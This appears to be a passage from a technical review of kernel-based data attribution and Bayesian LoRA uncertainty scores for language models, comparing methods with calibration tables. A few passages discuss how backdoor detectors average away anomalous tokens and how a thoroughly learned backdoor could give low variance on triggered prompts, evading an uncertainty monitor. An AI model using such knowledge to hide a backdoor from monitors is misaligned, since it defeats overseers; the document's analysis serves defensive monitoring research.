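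*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that the whole approach may fail because changes in the weights do not reliably track changes in behaviour. More recent work finds problems that are easier to fix. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each answer. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to under 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

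The loss caused part of the problem. If p is the model's probability for a token, the gradient of the usual loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). It therefore almost vanishes for any token the model has learned well, including the token that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then shrinks that token's contribution further. In one test, switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by gradient similarity from 1% to 100%.

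Anomaly detection can work even when attribution is poor. Predicting the effect of retraining is harder than separating two groups of inputs, and the high AUROC scores show that weak estimates can separate groups that are very different. But weak estimates make it less certain that a low correlation indicates a different internal process. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models in *Under the Influence* and found that influential examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property under study.

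Yu and colleagues' finding may also apply to Keenan and colleagues' detector, which averages the usual loss over all the tokens in the model's reply. In the backdoor tests, the whole reply was anomalous. If a backdoor changed one line in a long program, only a few tokens would be anomalous, and averaging could easily hide them.

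## Whether kernel-based uncertainty scores stay valid

Sampling weights near the trained ones, as the loss-trace detector does, can also measure how confident a model should be in its answers. If many nearby settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but disagree about a new question, the data don't determine the answer. The linearised Laplace approximation expresses this idea as a formula that contains the empirical NTK. A developer could use the resulting score to decide which answers a person should check.

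### From a spread of weights to a variance

The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any fine-tuning data arrive. The usual choice is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ for each weight, and with LoRA it covers only the entries of the two small matrices. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the weights given the data is the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior, up to a constant. Suppose fine-tuning has reached the peak of this sum, at weights θ̂. Near the peak, the sum looks like an upside-down parabola, so the probability looks like a bell curve:

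θ ~ N(θ̂, Σ), where Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F is the curvature of the training loss, summed over the examples. Researchers usually build it from first derivatives, which guarantees that it has no negative curvature. The next step replaces the network with its linearised model around θ̂. A linear function of normally distributed weights is itself normally distributed, with this variance:

v(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀ · Σ · ∇f(x)

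The variance is large if the output at x depends on combinations of weights that the training data left free.

For squared loss with noise variance σ², F is ΦᵀΦ/σ², where Φ has the gradient of each training example as a row. A standard identity for inverting such matrices then gives:

v(x) = (1/λ) · [K(x, x) − K(x, X) · (K(X, X) + λσ²I)⁻¹ · K(X, x)]

This is the variance formula of Gaussian-process regression, a Bayesian version of kernel regression, with the empirical NTK at θ̂ as the kernel. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much of it the training examples remove. The formula does not include the training targets, so with squared loss and a fixed kernel, a developer could compute v(x) before fine-tuning and forecast which inputs the data would leave uncertain. For classification, F also depends on the model's predicted probabilities.

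### Fresh and stale scores

A score computed at the fine-tuned weights requires only that the network be close to linear across the spread of weights that Σ describes. Like the loss-trace detector, it does not require fixed features. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, tested a closely related approximation by drawing random LoRA updates in a small network. For updates of rank 8 or more, the predicted variance was within 2% of the true variance when the outputs' average variance was at most 0.003. When the average variance reached 0.1, the error exceeded 50%.

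A score computed before fine-tuning and reused afterwards does require fixed features, and a small invented example shows how it can fail. Let the prior variance be 1 and the noise variance 0.1. The model has one training example, with gradient (1, 0), and a test input with the same gradient. The test input's variance is then:

1 − 1²/(1 + 0.1) = 0.09

Now suppose that fine-tuning turns the test input's gradient by 60 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), and leaves the training example's gradient alone. The kernel value between them falls from 1 to 0.5, and the variance becomes:

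1 − 0.5²/(1 + 0.1) = 0.77

The stale score is still 0.09, so a monitor using it would treat the model as nearly certain about an input, even though the model's training example now has little bearing on that input.

The developer might instead store Σ and combine it with new gradients, which avoids another pass over the training data. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Gradient that turns by 60° | Recomputed score | Old score | Old Σ, new gradients |
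|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Test input | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Training example | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Storing Σ helps only if the training example's gradient has not changed. If both gradients rotate together, the stored Σ causes a false alarm, for much the same reason that a shared rotation breaks a frozen probe until the developer realigns it.

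Much smaller changes also matter, because the variance is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Turning the test input's gradient by 20 degrees more than doubles the variance, from 0.09 to 0.20. After this turn, the kernel matrix for the two inputs still has a cosine of 0.9995 with the original, as high as almost any that researchers measured during LoRA fine-tuning. With a noise variance of 0.01, the same turn would raise the variance nearly thirteenfold. A high kernel cosine is therefore especially weak evidence that an old uncertainty score is still valid.

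### Laplace-LoRA

The first application to LoRA fine-tuning came from Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. Fine-tuned language models are often overconfident, particularly after training on small datasets. The method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. Run the training examples through the fine-tuned model to estimate F. LLaMA 2-7B has about six million trainable weights with rank-8 LoRA, so the full F would have some 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part by a product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It stores the larger of the two in low-rank form.
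3. Choose λ to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. This needs no held-out examples.
4. For each test question, compute the mean and covariance of the logits, draw samples from that distribution, convert each sample to probabilities and average them.

Estimating F increased memory use by about 1% to 5%. Yang and colleagues repeated the estimate ten times during training, which added about 10% to the time, so doing it once should add about 1%. But the fourth step also needs gradients for every test question, which is a larger burden for a deployed model.

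Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On WG-S, a small set of common-sense questions with two options, LLaMA 2-7B had an error of 31.2 points after 5,000 training steps. Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 2.1 with almost no change in accuracy, while averaging three separately fine-tuned models reduced it only to 24.7.

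A correction this large requires a wide spread in the logits. By a common approximation, lowering a model's confidence in one of two options from 99% to 75% requires a variance of about 42 in the gap between their logits. A real network is unlikely to be linear over such a range. The score may still be useful, but it describes the linearised model rather than what the real network would do at the sampled weights. Yang and colleagues note that predicting with the linearised model usually works better than putting sampled weights into the real one, and this mismatch may be why.

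Temperature scaling is a much simpler remedy. It divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out examples. This makes every prediction less extreme without changing the model's preferred answer. To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and used it to choose both the temperature and λ. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Task | Fine-tuning alone | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all LoRA layers |
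|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG-S | 30.8 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| WG-M | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The full version of Laplace-LoRA had a lower error than temperature scaling on five of the six tasks, though often by only a point or two. The last-layer version, which treats only the LoRA weights in the output layer as uncertain, did about as well as the full one. When the marginal likelihood set λ, the last-layer version had done much worse, with an error of 22.8 on WG-S against 2.1 for the full version. Much of that gap may therefore have come from the choice of λ, although the two comparisons also used different checkpoints and amounts of training data.

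Yang and colleagues also took a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other subjects. With λ set by the marginal likelihood, Laplace-LoRA cut the calibration error from 34.2 to 15.8 on computer science and from 35.2 to 24.7 on law. An error of 25 points is still too large for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence.

### Ensembles of linearised networks

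Deep ensembles measure uncertainty well but take a lot of compute, because they train several networks from different random weights and compare their predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version called NUQLS that takes less compute. It linearises one trained network, adds random noise of variance γ² to the weights, and trains the linearised model on the original data again. Repeating this with new noise gives an ensemble, and the spread of its predictions is the uncertainty score.

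Gradient descent moves the weights of a linear model only along the gradients of the training examples. Noise in every other direction survives training, so the members agree on the training data and disagree most where an input's gradient lies outside those directions. For squared loss, the variance of their predictions is:

v(x) = γ² · [K(x, x) − K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · K(X, x)]

This is the Laplace formula with no noise in the targets. Training the ensemble also avoids inverting K(X, X), which can be numerically unstable. The proof requires linearly independent training gradients and does not cover the usual classification loss, though the method worked with that loss in experiments.

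On a protein regression dataset, NUQLS took 1.4 seconds and a deep ensemble took 1,015. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they took 89 and 1,587 seconds. NUQLS also separated familiar from unfamiliar images better on FashionMNIST, with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.876 for the deep ensemble. A last-layer Laplace approximation scored 0.841, barely above the original network's 0.840. The networks tested were small, and the calibration gains were small because the original networks were already well calibrated.

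### Whether the last layer is enough

If we treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain, the kernel reduces to its output-layer part, r(x) · r(x′), where r(x) is the final activation vector. The matrix we need to invert then has one row for each entry of r(x), so the method takes far less computation. However, it ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, add some of it back. Let e(x) be the gradient with respect to all the earlier weights. Their method, Rich-BLL, uses the training data to find the matrix A that best predicts e(x) as A · r(x). It then replaces the last-layer kernel with:

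K_rich(x, x′) = r(x)ᵀ · (I + AᵀA) · r(x′)

The added term AᵀA can only increase the prior variance, so the final variance is never below that of the plain last layer. A subsampled version that estimates the matrices from part of the training data (40% in the regression tests) was nearly as accurate.

On CIFAR-10, subsampled Rich-BLL had a calibration error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.6 for a plain last layer. It also raised the AUROC for detecting images from other datasets, from 0.88 to 0.91 on house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100. Dropout, which randomly switches off units and compares the resulting predictions, was better calibrated (1.3 points) and about as good at detection (0.92 and 0.61). Rich-BLL helped more in a decision task where a good action earns a high reward only in rare situations. At the hardest setting, it cut the reward lost to bad choices from 55.8% to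 21.8% of what random play loses.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained these networks with muP. Rich-BLL can handle the feature learning that muP allows because it computes the gradients after training. Its main limitation is that the variance still depends only on r(x), so two inputs with the same final activations get the same score, even if earlier layers processed them differently.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about plain last layers. Their large study, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, used ensembles like those of NUQLS to compare the full linearised network with its last layer. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews, and tested whether the variance was higher when the model was wrong.

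| | Full network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 0.823 ± 0.025 |
| Time | 2.55 hours | 0.26 hours |
| Memory | 71 GB | 21 GB |

Neither version was consistently better on regression or image tasks either. The accompanying theory covers networks with random weights, where the full kernel has an advantage only if the training examples far outnumber the units in each layer. This advantage disappeared in the small networks that Wilson and colleagues trained.

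The two 2026 papers used some of the same regression datasets, including one on concrete strength, so the data do not explain the disagreement. Their procedures differ more, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues keep the network's predictions and add a variance, whereas Wilson and colleagues refit the linearised models. A poorly chosen prior scale can also make last-layer uncertainty estimates look overconfident, as may have happened in the Laplace-LoRA experiments. For language models, the available results support starting with the last layer and setting its prior scale on held-out data.

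### The 2026 benchmark of Bayesian LoRA

Laplace-LoRA also set the standard tests for later methods, but Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that current models can already do many of these tasks before fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A method can therefore score well just by making the model less confident.

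The benchmark covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and models that also take images. One of the methods, BLoB, learns a variance for each entry of one LoRA matrix during fine-tuning. It then runs the full network with sampled weights, so it does not use a linearised model or a kernel. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Model and task | Fine-tuning alone | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
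|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, ARC-Easy | 16.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6B, ARC-Challenge | 36.3 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.6B, OpenBookQA | 20.9 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.7B, ARC-Easy | 8.4 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| 1.7B, ARC-Challenge | 20.0 | 6.4 | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| 1.7B, OpenBookQA | 10.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Laplace-LoRA was unreliable, and on ARC-Easy with the 1.7B model it nearly doubled the calibration error. Temperature scaling was never far behind BLoB and needs only one pass through the network per question, whereas BLoB used ten. Laplace-LoRA was also slower than an ordinary fine-tuned model, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, attribute part of this overhead to the gradients it needs at test time. Their method, ScalaBL, samples only a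 few numbers per layer and works on a model with 32 billion weights.

Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning when data were scarce. On sets of 160 to 10,234 common-sense questions, this advantage faded as the sets grew. In another test, a model started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly chose which ones people should label next. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did not improve on it because so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature.

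Samplawski and colleagues also added heavy noise to medical scans. Ordinary fine-tuned models stayed confident in their wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA and most of the other Bayesian methods became less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. They recommend that developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier collect held-out data and fit a temperature.

The strongest argument for a kernel score is that it can distinguish two inputs with identical logits when one is close to the training data and the other is far from it, whereas temperature scaling gives both the same confidence. But the benchmark provides little evidence that Laplace-LoRA uses this ability well in language models.

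### What a fresh score leaves out

Even a score computed at the current weights describes only one trained model and its close neighbours. Another training run might have learned different features and reached a different answer, and small changes to θ̂ would not reveal that. Deep ensembles can find such solutions, which may explain why they were the strongest method in Wilson and colleagues' image tests. Wilson and colleagues found similar results for full networks and last layers, and infer that uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Their experiment supports this only for features near those the network learned, since both versions start from the same trained weights.

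Ensembles of LoRA models have a similar limitation, because their members all start from the same pretrained model and probably share most of its features. This may be why averaging three of them helped LLaMA 2-7B so little.

A wrong answer can also have a low variance, because the variance depends on whether the input's gradient lies in directions that the training data constrained. The gradient can lie in those directions even for an input unlike anything in the training data, if the network processes it much as it processes training inputs. A model that had thoroughly learned a backdoor could have a low variance on triggered prompts, because its training data determined how to respond to them.

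A high variance cannot correct a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question either. The sampled logits are centred on the model's own, so averaging over them moves its confidence towards 50% but never past it. After Laplace-LoRA, LLaMA 2-7B still answered only 37% of the law questions correctly. Its calibration error was 25 points, so if it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 62%.

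All these language-model tests use classification or multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether a kernel score would flag an unusual refusal or a harmful line in a long answer.

### A direct test of staleness

To measure staleness, a researcher could fine-tune a model on one dataset, compute its uncertainty scores, and then fine-tune it on a second dataset. The old scores should change even if the features do not, because the second dataset contains new information. Three scores would separate the two effects:

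| Score | Gradients | Training data included |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Before the second stage | First dataset |
| Fixed-kernel forecast | Before the second stage | Both datasets |
| Recomputed | After the second stage | Both datasets |

The added data causes the difference between the stale score and the forecast. For squared loss, the changed gradients cause the difference between the forecast and the recomputed score. For classification, the researcher would also have to hold the predicted probabilities fixed when computing F, or count their effect separately.

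The researcher should then use each score to predict the updated model's errors on the same questions, including questions unlike those in either dataset. They would measure how well each score ranks the errors and how many answers it flags at a threshold set before the update. The natural baselines would be a temperature fitted before the second stage and one refitted afterwards.

None of the papers discussed here reports such a test. The closest evidence comes from Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, who compute the prior scale before fine-tuning and use it afterwards. To estimate the scale, they compare the pretrained model's errors on pairs of examples with the empirical NTK values for those pairs. If examples with a large kernel value tend to have similar errors, a shared change in the weights can explain those errors, and the estimated prior allows larger weight changes.

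Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with 64 to 4,096 training examples. The estimate took at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning took 30 to 40 minutes. The estimate gave better probabilities than fine-tuning alone in all 46 runs, and better ones than the marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. However, they still estimate the curvature and compute the gradients after fine-tuning. Only one number is computed before fine-tuning, and because it averages over many pairs of examples, it can stay accurate despite errors in individual kernel entries that would ruin the score for a single input.

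A first test could take fairly little work, because Yang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and fitted a new Laplace approximation at each one. Comparing the scores from step 1,000 with those recomputed at step 10,000 would show how quickly the scores become outdated during ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on a single dataset.
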